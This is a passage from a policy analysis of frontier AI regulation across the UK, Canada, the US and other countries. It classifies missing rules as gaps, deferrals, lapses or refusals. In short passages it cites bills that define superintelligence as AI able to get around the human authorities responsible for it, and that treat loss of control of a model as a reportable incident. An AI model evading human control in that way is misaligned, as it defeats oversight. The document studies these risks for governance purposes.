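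The recorded reason for deleting SB 53's audit clause, "opposition concerns", indicates who objected but not why. Companies might have feared the cost, the exposure of trade secrets or a shortage of competent auditors. The business groups' September letter doesn't help, because the clause was already gone and they had no need to argue against it. Their July and August letters would be better evidence, along with lobbying disclosures, dated drafts, and emails between Wiener's office and the governor's. If a company's proposed edits matched the final text word for word, that would nearly prove who was behind the changes, but not why legislators agreed to them.

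Researchers can also watch what lawmakers do when the stated reason no longer applies. If a shortage of auditors was the obstacle in California, SB 813 and the new registry should remove it within a few years, and legislators should become more willing to require audits. If approved auditors are plentiful in 2030 and nobody revives the audit clause, the shortage was probably not the main reason.

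The same kind of check works on governments that rely on other laws. If Switzerland is counting on the EU to supervise frontier developers, its officials should be seeking access to the incident reports that reach Brussels. If Australia really expects existing law to be enough, the institute it set up to look for gaps should be publishing what it finds. Australia's decision may also reflect a change of minister. Ed Husic, who proposed the guardrails, lost the industry portfolio in May 2025, seven months before the government dropped them. The new minister may have looked at the same laws and reached a different conclusion, or may have wanted something different from the start. Cabinet papers could show which, but Australia normally keeps them closed for twenty years.

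## What does a promised or stalled bill show?

Australia's government announced what it would do instead of its guardrails, but the British government left its plans unresolved. It promised a law for frontier developers in July 2024 and, by December 2026, had neither introduced a bill nor formally dropped the plan. British law had no binding duty aimed at these companies throughout that time, though the reason it had none changed.

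### Britain's missed dates

Before Labour came to power, the Conservative government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* made a case for future "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable models. Ministers had already deferred such rules, so their absence could not later be an unaddressed gap.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, 10 Downing Street's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), the legislative programme that the monarch reads out to Parliament, committed ministers only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The published text names a bill in brackets after most of the laws it announces, including a Football Governance Bill, but not after the sentence on AI, so ministers probably had no draft yet.

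In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that the government would legislate the following year, according to Tech Monitor. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who campaigns for an AI law, recalls in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) that people expected a draft by the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025. Neither appeared. In early 2025 the government delayed the bill until the summer, and in June postponed it for at least another year in favour of a wider law that would also cover copyright, as Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reported. These were deferrals, because ministers named a later date each time.

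The bill had been deferred to the parliamentary session that opened on 13 May 2026. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, noted that the government's programme for that session included no AI bill. If ministers had said nothing more, the deferral would have become a lapse.

### What the bill would have required

A promised bill is evidence only about the duties it would have contained, and Kyle's bill was modest. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make the AI Security Institute independent of his department. In December 2024 he told lawmakers that developers would not face stricter conditions on safety testing, according to Hersey (2024).

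The science minister, Patrick Vallance, answered questions about the plan in the House of Lords on 21 November 2024. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), part of the official record of Parliament, shows that he promised binding requirements while defending the voluntary approach to testing as "the correct one". He also said that suggestions about how people might report safety issues were important to consider "for the future". Ministers had therefore deferred incident reporting before they deferred the bill, so the King's Speech is not evidence that Britain supported a reporting duty in 2024.

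### Was the delay meant to please Washington?

Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons technology committee, asked Vallance whether the bill was missing because US Vice President JD Vance and Elon Musk had criticised European AI regulation. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) also cites anonymous Labour sources who said ministers were holding the bill back to please the Trump administration. The department replied that it was still refining its proposals.

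The circumstances fit this explanation. In February 2025 the UK joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, and it dropped the word "Safety" from the name of its AI institute. But the draft expected by the end of 2024 was already late when Donald Trump took office, and there were other reasons for delay, including copyright, which had already held up a separate data bill as the two Houses sent that bill back and forth. A Labour supporter of regulation blamed "competing priorities" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

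Later events slightly weaken the explanation that ministers held back mainly for fear of offending Washington. In June 2026 the White House set up its own voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Ministers could then have proposed something similar in law with less risk of offence, but two days later a minister told the Lords that the government would work through existing regulators. The anonymous sources may have been right about February 2025, but their account doesn't explain the decision of May 2026.

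### From deferral to reliance

Ministers' answers in Parliament changed before the policy officially did. In April 2025 the government said it would "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation" (Hansard, 2025). By June Vallance was answering a written question by saying that AI "is not unregulated in the UK", because data protection, competition and equality law already applied (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In November another minister, Baroness Lloyd, could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill".

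On 4 June 2026, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, pressed Lloyd to explain why the government had dropped its original commitment. Lloyd defended relying on existing regulators, saying that AI has a wide range of applications and that these regulators understand their own sectors and can regulate it at the point of use (Hansard, 2026).

It is a weak explanation, though. The government already held this view when it promised the bill, so the view can't be what changed its mind. Vallance had said the same about regulators in November 2024, to explain why the new law should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Existing regulators would handle hospitals and banks, and the bill would handle the few companies that no sector regulator supervises. Holmes adds that the government had indicated that frontier AI needed new primary legislation.

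The voluntary agreements that the bill would have made binding have also come under strain. In September 2026 LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* relayed a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, so cooperation had not collapsed, but it now depended on each company's decision about each model, which a statute would have taken out of the company's hands.

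### The committee's ten weaknesses

Also in September 2026, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, summarises its report, *Guardrails for Growth*, which identifies ten weaknesses in UK safeguards:

1. Nobody has defined unacceptable harms or set thresholds for risk.
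2. The state has no legal power to gain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, testing, internal use and containment are insufficient.
5. Developers do not have to produce independently reviewed safety assessments before deploying high-risk systems.
6. They do not have to report incidents or near misses.
7. The state has no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment.
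8. Safeguards are insufficient for models whose release nobody can reverse.
9. Liability rules and routes to redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Six of these are missing rules. In the other four (numbers 4, 8, 9 and 10), the committee found some protection but thought it too weak.

After this report, no minister can plausibly claim to have overlooked near misses. But a select committee can only recommend, so its report doesn't show what the government decided. The government's response to each recommendation would show that. The government may have rejected some and deferred others, and a single label for "the UK's silence on frontier AI" would hide the difference.

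The committee also wants a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training and suspend services. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, had tried to give the institute itself a basis in statute, as Kyle once promised. His private member's bill was never debated because it was not drawn in the ballot that allots time to such bills, which makes its failure a clear case of a lapse rather than a decision.

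### Two refusals in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence in the UK. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible (Mondaq, 2026). Ministers would also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning resources that could contribute to building such a system.

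*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the ban but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. No 10 replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

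The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. The government had already refused the ban by then. Private members' bills rarely become law, mostly because Parliament gives them so little time. If this one runs out of time, a researcher who reads only the parliamentary record will see a lapse. It is better described as a refusal, which is clear from the government's statements, because ministers control most of the Commons timetable and could have found time for a bill they wanted.

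Peers proposed a narrower measure, a "kill switch". Their amendments to a cybersecurity bill would have let the technology secretary order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems as a last resort. The Cabinet Office replied that the UK could not "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access would not prevent people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere. The government rejected this power for ministers, but that doesn't settle whether developers should have to be able to shut down their own models, the duty that California dropped. The government's reason has little bearing on that question.

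### Is Britain waiting for an international agreement?

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and that humans must keep control of it. He called on other countries to agree urgently on guardrails. He wants the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027.

Burnham and the committee are close on substance. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists quick incident reporting by developers and checks by independent experts among the guardrails Burnham wants other countries to accept. Both are on the committee's list. If ministers hold back a British reporting duty until other countries agree, its absence is again a deferral, this time conditional on an international agreement.

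The committee had warned against such a wait, saying that pursuing an agreement must not delay safeguards at home. Britain also could not meet that condition by itself. Whatever the motive in 2025, a British law that waited for the G20 would depend partly on the United States, a member whose president, Trump, has dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, 2026).

The parliamentary calendar doesn't force ministers to wait. The next King's Speech is unlikely before late 2027, according to a September article on Mondaq, but a government can introduce a bill that wasn't in the last one. The 2024 speech ended with the customary line that "other measures will be laid before you". If the G20 meets in November 2027 and agrees nothing on AI, and no British bill follows, any such deferral will be close to becoming a lapse.

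### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Britain never published its bill, whereas Canada's spent two and a half years in Parliament, so it can be classified at each stage.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced in June 2022. The rest of the bill would have rewritten the country's privacy law. The act covered "high-impact" AI systems and left the government to define that term later in regulations. Those responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce its risks, and to notify the minister if its use caused material harm or was likely to. The notification duty could have covered some of the near misses that California later cut from SB 53.

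ChatGPT came out five months after the bill. The 2022 text had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so on that narrower question there was something close to a gap. Champagne addressed it in late 2023 by sending amendments to the Commons industry committee. One group covered general-purpose systems, defined as those designed for many purposes, including ones their developers had not foreseen. Before making such systems available, companies would have had to assess them, reduce their risks and test whether the safeguards worked.

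The committee began going through the bill clause by clause in spring 2024, starting with the privacy sections. It had not reached the AI part when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued. Prorogation ends a session and every government bill still before Parliament.

Of the four conditions that courts look for, Canada easily met awareness. It had a drafted text and a ministry able to administer it, so it probably did not lack capacity. The committee had an opportunity but used it for the other half of the bill. Nobody voted on the general-purpose amendments, so there is no record of anyone with authority rejecting them. Canada's silence in January 2025 was therefore a lapse.

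Canadian practice allows the Commons to revive a government bill in the next session at the stage it had reached. The new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election the day before the next session was due to open, so the Commons never had that chance. After an election, a government has to introduce the bill again from the beginning.

Carney's Liberals won in April 2025, and he appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. In June, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The government did not bring the act back. When Schwab and colleagues closed their search at the end of July 2026, neither Canada nor any other non-EU jurisdiction in their sample legally required developers to evaluate their models.

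### When a lapse becomes a decision

The longer a government has had the chance to revive a lapsed bill and hasn't, the more likely it is to have decided against it. Suppose that, when a bill dies, a government is equally likely to want it back or to be glad it is gone. Suppose also that a government that wants it back has a 50 percent chance of reintroducing it each year, and one that doesn't never tries. After a year without a new bill, the chance that the government has decided against it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 67 percent. After two years it is 80 percent. Only time in which the government could have acted should count, so the count for Canada starts when the new Parliament opened in May 2025, not at prorogation.

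A comparison with another bill is more informative than the passage of time. Canada's cybersecurity bill, C-26, also died in January 2025, but Carney's government reintroduced it as C-8 in June, within weeks of Parliament's return. The government therefore had the time and the drafters to revive a lapsed technology bill, and it revived C-26 rather than the act. Together with Solomon's remark, this makes it reasonable to say that Canada has refused the act as a package.

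It is less certain whether the government has refused the general-purpose duties. Solomon's objection to too much regulation would apply to them as well. But the act also drew other complaints, including that the government had drafted it with little consultation and left its main definitions to later regulations. A short bill on frontier developers would avoid both faults, and a government that objected mainly to those faults might accept it. The frontier question is best classed as a probable refusal. It would become a deferral if a minister said the government would return to those duties by a set date.

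The same reasoning applies to Lord Holmes's bill for an AI regulator. A first version passed the Lords and fell at the 2024 election. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) shows that the second got no further than its first reading, a formality without debate, in March 2025. Both bills lapsed, but the government could have adopted either text. It instead told Parliament that it preferred existing regulators, so it is now refusing to create a single AI regulator.

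### Four bills still waiting

Brazil's bill is the furthest along. A senator introduced it in May 2023, and the Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. It would grade AI systems by risk, add duties for general-purpose models, and require reports of serious incidents. Chile's government sent a risk-based bill to Congress in May 2024 that would ban the most dangerous uses. The president who sent it has since left office. Nigeria's 2024 National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill would require regular impact assessments of high-risk systems. Schwab and colleagues count the duties that Nigeria and Kenya are drafting for AI providers among the most demanding in their sample.

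Kenya's bill is the newest and may be the first to fail. iAfrica's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* describes a proposal by Senator Karen Nyamu for an AI commissioner who would sort systems into four levels of risk. On 7 October 2026 a Senate committee advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill until the government had finished its national AI policy. The Senate listed the bill for second reading on 26 November and had published no outcome by 1 December. If senators follow the committee's advice, the delay will have an unusually firm end date, because Kenya's High Court has told ministers and legislators to settle both an AI policy and an AI law by 13 May 2027.

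A pending bill shows that somebody has considered the questions it covers, so the lack of rules on those questions is not a gap that nobody has noticed. But a bill that grades hospital and banking software by risk may not cover whether a frontier developer must report losing control of a model.

A promised or stalled bill doesn't show that the country agrees with the rule, either. Kenya's bill shows what one senator wanted, and the committee that studied it thought it premature. Brazil's shows what a majority of one chamber would accept in 2024. It has since spent two years in the other chamber, possibly because of careful revision, quiet opposition or a crowded calendar. Chile's shows what a former government wanted. To know whether any of these countries accepts a reporting duty, a researcher would have to find out who has voted for that clause and whether they could still pass it.

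## Has the United States Congress decided not to regulate frontier AI?

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Congress has imposed no safety duties of its own on frontier developers. But it could let states regulate developers and still want to regulate them itself, so the vote does not show that Congress has decided to leave the subject to the states.

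### What 99 senators agreed on

The moratorium would have frozen state regulation without adding federal safety rules. The House had already passed the budget bill that included it. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced a separate vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

As in Norland's parliament, members who voted the same way could have had different reasons. Some senators may have wanted federal duties in place before blocking state rules, while others may have wanted the federal government to stay out altogether or simply thought ten years was too long. The vote total therefore doesn't show how many of them want federal duties.

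The vote is excellent evidence that senators decided against the moratorium. They knew what it would do, had the power and a direct chance to reject it, and recorded the result, so the vote meets all four conditions that courts look for. But they rejected a ten-year freeze with nothing in exchange, which doesn't show whether they would accept a shorter freeze or one that comes with federal rules. The total probably also overstates the opposition, since senators who expect to lose often join the winning side.

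Republican leaders tried again to ban state AI laws within five months. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that on 18 November 2025 President Trump asked House Republicans to put a ban into the annual defence bill or pass it separately, and that House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said they would try. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to the defence bill because most of them think it has to pass. Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban* describes a letter of protest from 36 state attorneys general of both parties, after 40 had opposed the earlier moratorium.

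The defence bill did not include the ban. This omission is best classed as a lapse and is much weaker evidence than the Senate vote, because leaders may drop a provision when they lack the votes for it or don't want an argument about AI to delay military funding.

### What the White House wants left alone

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and deny some federal broadband money to states that have them.

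The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and has the president's advisers draft a proposal for Congress. It justifies the measures against states as necessary "until such a national standard exists". It also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. In December 2025, then, the president thought Congress should supply the missing federal standard, provided that it was light and displaced conflicting state laws.

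Three months later, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) laid out for Congress what the standard should contain. It recommends creating no new federal body to make AI rules and relying on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also recommends barring states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security. Its only recommendation on frontier models is that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand them and make plans for any concerns.

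The administration believes that training AI models on copyrighted works is lawful but accepts that others disagree, so the framework explicitly asks Congress to do nothing that would affect how the courts settle the question. The framework has no similar passage on incident reports or audits, so it isn't evidence that the administration considered and rejected either.

If Congress enacted the framework as written, no state could regulate the development of frontier models, and no new federal body would do so. Congress would then have chosen to free developers from state rules, much as federal officials' decision not to ban large tankers overrode Washington State's ban. But a president's recommendation has no such effect unless Congress enacts it.

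### A voluntary scheme, then a licence

The administration made a clearer decision about reviewing models before release. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an order that would allow such models to be released only "after they've been proven safe".

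Developers' participation is voluntary under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House order that Trump signed on 2 June. They can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough in cyber operations to be covered. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), officials reportedly edited the order in response to industry concerns.

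In June 2026, the executive branch rejected compulsory review in writing after officials had considered it publicly. Trump had already revoked, in January 2025, President Biden's order telling the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on their training and safety tests. Neither decision binds Congress, which could still pass a law requiring both review and reporting.

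Ten days after the June order, the Commerce Department imposed a requirement close to what the order had disclaimed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, including foreign employees of Anthropic in the United States. The company said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

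The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and existing export regulations. If it read them correctly, older law already lets the government restrict some frontier models, and a list of AI statutes understates what Congress has authorized. Mayer Brown calls the reading novel. The department had previously advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued, arguing among other things that the letter exceeds the department's authority.

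Mayer Brown also points to a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The firm sees the bill as a sign that legislators think the department lacks this power now. That puts too much weight on a bill that is not yet law. Legislators also sometimes write bills to confirm a power they think already exists, or to end an argument about it. The department's earlier advice is better evidence because it is the department's own reading of the same rules.

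The episode also makes the June order look less voluntary. A developer deciding whether to offer the government early access now knows that the alternative may be a licence requirement that takes its product offline for weeks.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks, hire licensed auditors and protect whistleblowers. They would also have had to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development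 of AI models for three years.

Few of the states' defenders liked the exchange. Two hundred and three state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They included Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had helped to stop. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One co-chair, Ted Lieu, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

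Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. It has three tiers of duties, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
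| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass an annual independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

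According to its sponsors' summary, the bill counts unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if no one is killed or injured. California removed these cases from its own definition in 2025. However, the sponsors keep California's narrower wording on deception.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and developers could challenge an order in court. Federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This might not prevent another letter like the one Anthropic received, because the department could again cite foreign military intelligence.

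In their summary, the sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute they meant the original bill's bar on new state duties to target. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in Capitol Releases, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked that state laws survive until their federal replacements are ready. The new federal official would have 180 days to write the main rules. If state duties ended on the day the bill became law, there might be a six-month gap in which neither the states nor the federal government imposed some of them.

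### Why nobody has voted on it

The 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in July the House Science Committee passed the parts sent to it, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for one in November and a vote on a combined package in December, and called the process "frustratingly slow".

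On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. The Speaker controls the floor, so if Johnson said the House would not consider duties for frontier AI, that would be good evidence of a refusal. Leaving the bills off the schedule is weaker evidence, because he may object to them or simply have other priorities. Sam Liccardo, one of the 107, said the argument he hears against safety rules is competition with China. That explains some members' opposition but doesn't show how many hold that view.

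On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, an approach called "floor preemption". Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also make companies disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

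Floor pre-emption is hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal law in some ways and looser in others. Suppose the federal act requires developers to report every theft of model weights within 15 days, while a state requires a report within 72 hours, but only if the theft leads to a death. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer thefts. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and the two methods might give opposite answers. The full text, which Trahan has not released, may settle this.

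### What the midterms change

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats in November 2026 and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. When the new Congress opens in January, every bill from the old one that has not become law will expire, including the FRONTIER Act. The calendar would cause that lapse, as in Canada, so whether Trahan's party reintroduces the bill will be much better evidence of what Congress has decided.

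The election gives supporters of frontier duties control of committees and the floor schedule, which they lacked in 2026. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would still need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to reach those totals. If Congress passed the revised bill and Trump vetoed it, the lack of a federal duty would result from the president's refusal, even though majorities in both chambers had voted for one.

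Keith reports that at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive federal law would pass within a year, and Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, did not expect one. A third speaker, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

Applying the courts' four conditions to Congress gives different results for the two questions:

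| Condition | Federal duties on frontier developers | Stopping states from imposing duties |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Met: members have drafted detailed duties | Met: members have debated it since 2025 |
| Opportunity | Partly met: the FRONTIER Act has had no floor vote | Met: the Senate voted on it separately |
| Capacity | Met: Congress can regulate interstate commerce | Met, for the same reason |
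| Record of rejection | None | The 99 to 1 vote, on a ten-year freeze |
| Result | Unresolved, and heading for a lapse | Refusal of the ten-year freeze; a shorter or partial one is undecided |

Congress has not decided against regulating frontier AI. Members of both parties have drafted duties that would go further than California's, and neither chamber has voted on them. The FRONTIER Act is less than five months old, and its authors were still changing it in November, so the delay is too short to count as a decision. A longer delay could be seen as one, because Congress sets its own calendar. That argument will be stronger if Democrats control both chambers for a year and never bring a frontier bill to a vote.

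### Can a federal agency fill the silence?

Congress has left the states free to act, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has proposed a theory under which some state AI laws are already invalid. The theory is based on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement applying Section 5 to AI, as Executive Order 14365 had directed.

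Suppose an employer asks an AI model to rank job applicants, and a state anti-discrimination law leads the developer to adjust the rankings. Under the commission's theory, customers expect the model's most accurate answer, so adjusting it towards an objective they don't know about could deceive them. The developer would then break federal law by obeying state law, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's AI Act as its example of a law displaced in this way.

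Critics mainly reply that no statute supports this. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) wrote that "Section 5, by its terms, preempts no state law", and that state laws on deceptive practices have long been valid unless they cannot coexist with federal law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argued that the commission cannot pre-empt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that judging which outputs are accurate would violate the First Amendment. According to EPIC (2026), the commission has not shown that a company deceives anyone by complying with these laws.

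The critics have the stronger argument, although the FTC, unlike the oil companies in the Puerto Rico gasoline case, has a statute to rely on. The dispute is therefore about whether state law actually conflicts with that statute. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as distortion towards "undisclosed objectives". On that description, a developer could comply with both laws by telling customers that it had adjusted the model's answers. The FTC would have its strongest case against a state law that required a developer to change a model's answers and also forbade it to mention the change.

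Even if the theory succeeded, it would hardly affect the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require developers to publish plans and report incidents, not to change a model's answers. Other parts of Executive Order 14365 threaten these laws more directly, especially the instruction to consider a federal reporting standard. The task force can also argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, which doesn't depend on Congress having passed an AI statute.

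No court had ruled on the FTC's theory by the end of November 2026, and the Justice Department's task force had not produced a ruling either. Elon Musk's xAI had sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department had joined the case. But on 14 May, before any judge had decided whether the act was valid, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. Seven weeks later, the FTC was still citing the old act as its example.

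## Which questions does older law cover, and which has nobody addressed?

The FTC's theory rests on a 1914 statute, and the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June rested on one from 2018. Many governments rely on older law less visibly. They have no rule on frontier AI because officials believe that banking, cybersecurity or data protection rules already cover its failures. A researcher can test this belief by checking how those rules would apply to an AI failure.

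### How an old rule catches an AI failure

An older regime needs four things to detect an AI failure: a regulator, firms that it licenses, a channel through which those firms already report, and an event that obliges them to use it. Suppose a banking supervisor requires the banks it licenses to report within a day any system failure that stops payments or exposes customers' data. If a frontier model in one bank's payment software fails and payments stop for an afternoon, the bank files a report and the supervisor investigates, all under existing law.

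The bank also uses the model to answer letters from customers who are behind on their loans. After an update, the model spends six weeks wrongly telling them they can no longer dispute a debt, and 3,000 people pay money they don't owe. Payments run normally, no data leaks, and the transactions look like ordinary debt payments, so no rule requires the bank to report the error. The model's developer has no duty in either case, because the supervisor licenses only banks.

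Schwab and colleagues found eight reporting provisions that use older channels, created by rules on financial crime, cyberattacks, data and health breaches, and online safety. Seven of the eight are in guidance, not law. The older channels usually keep their original triggers, so an AI failure that causes no outage, data breach or suspicious transaction may not have to be reported, however serious it is.

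South Korea's AI statute creates no reporting channel, and the country's only reporting provision is in guidelines for the financial sector. Under the guidelines, financial companies should report at once if an AI incident that could grow into a threat to the financial system has occurred or may occur. The guidelines are voluntary, set no fixed deadline or penalty, and don't cover hospitals or AI developers. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a further rule for operators of the largest models, which may close part of the gap.

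Regulators can easily adapt existing reporting requirements to cover AI. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report when suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours. But both changes mainly concern people who use AI to commit fraud or break into systems, so the bank's misleading letters would probably not have to be reported under either.

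Another weakness of cyber-incident reporting is that the organisation under attack normally makes the report, and it may not know that the attacker is another company's AI model.

Older regimes can also be better than new AI laws. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reporting rules with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers technology failures at financial firms. Its thresholds include incidents that affect more than 100,000 clients, and firms must add together related incidents with the same root cause. If one faulty component caused fifteen failures that each affected 8,000 clients, the combined total of 120,000 would exceed that threshold, though no single failure would. California's AI law, SB 53, has no provision for adding incidents together.

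So a government can mistakenly believe that it has covered a question. The quickest check is to take one real incident and ask which firm would have had to report it, to whom, and what event would have triggered that duty. If officials can't answer, they have relied on the wrong law. If they still make no rule after learning of the mistake, their inaction needs another explanation.

### Guidance that works like law

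The opposite mistake is to treat a rule as optional when nobody subject to it would dare ignore it. An expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as "obey". The expert gave the example of national security screening of telecommunications suppliers, where companies understood which supplier the guidance targeted although the ministry didn't name it. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI for government works through procurement instead. Suppliers have to complete check sheets and pass tests before release and again after a major update, and a supplier that refuses can lose the contract.

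A 2026 guidance note from the United Arab Emirates' central bank calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. The note is soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended transparency about AI, and industry resisted at first, but chatbots on commercial sites there now identify themselves as AI.

In the Japanese and Emirati cases, the authority already had power over the people it was writing to. A financial regulator's advice to its licensees has weight because the regulator can raise it at the next inspection. All five financial-sector instruments in the study are soft law, yet Schwab and colleagues coded 15 of the 21 provisions in them as enforceable.

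Document searches miss most guidance that changes behaviour because researchers record legal form, and Japan's binding guidance has the same form as guidance that everyone ignores. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the Japanese pattern without an interview. Two of their three interviews, those on Japan and Chile, revealed such guidance, and the Emirati example came from a written review. Other countries in the sample probably have similar cases that nobody mentioned.

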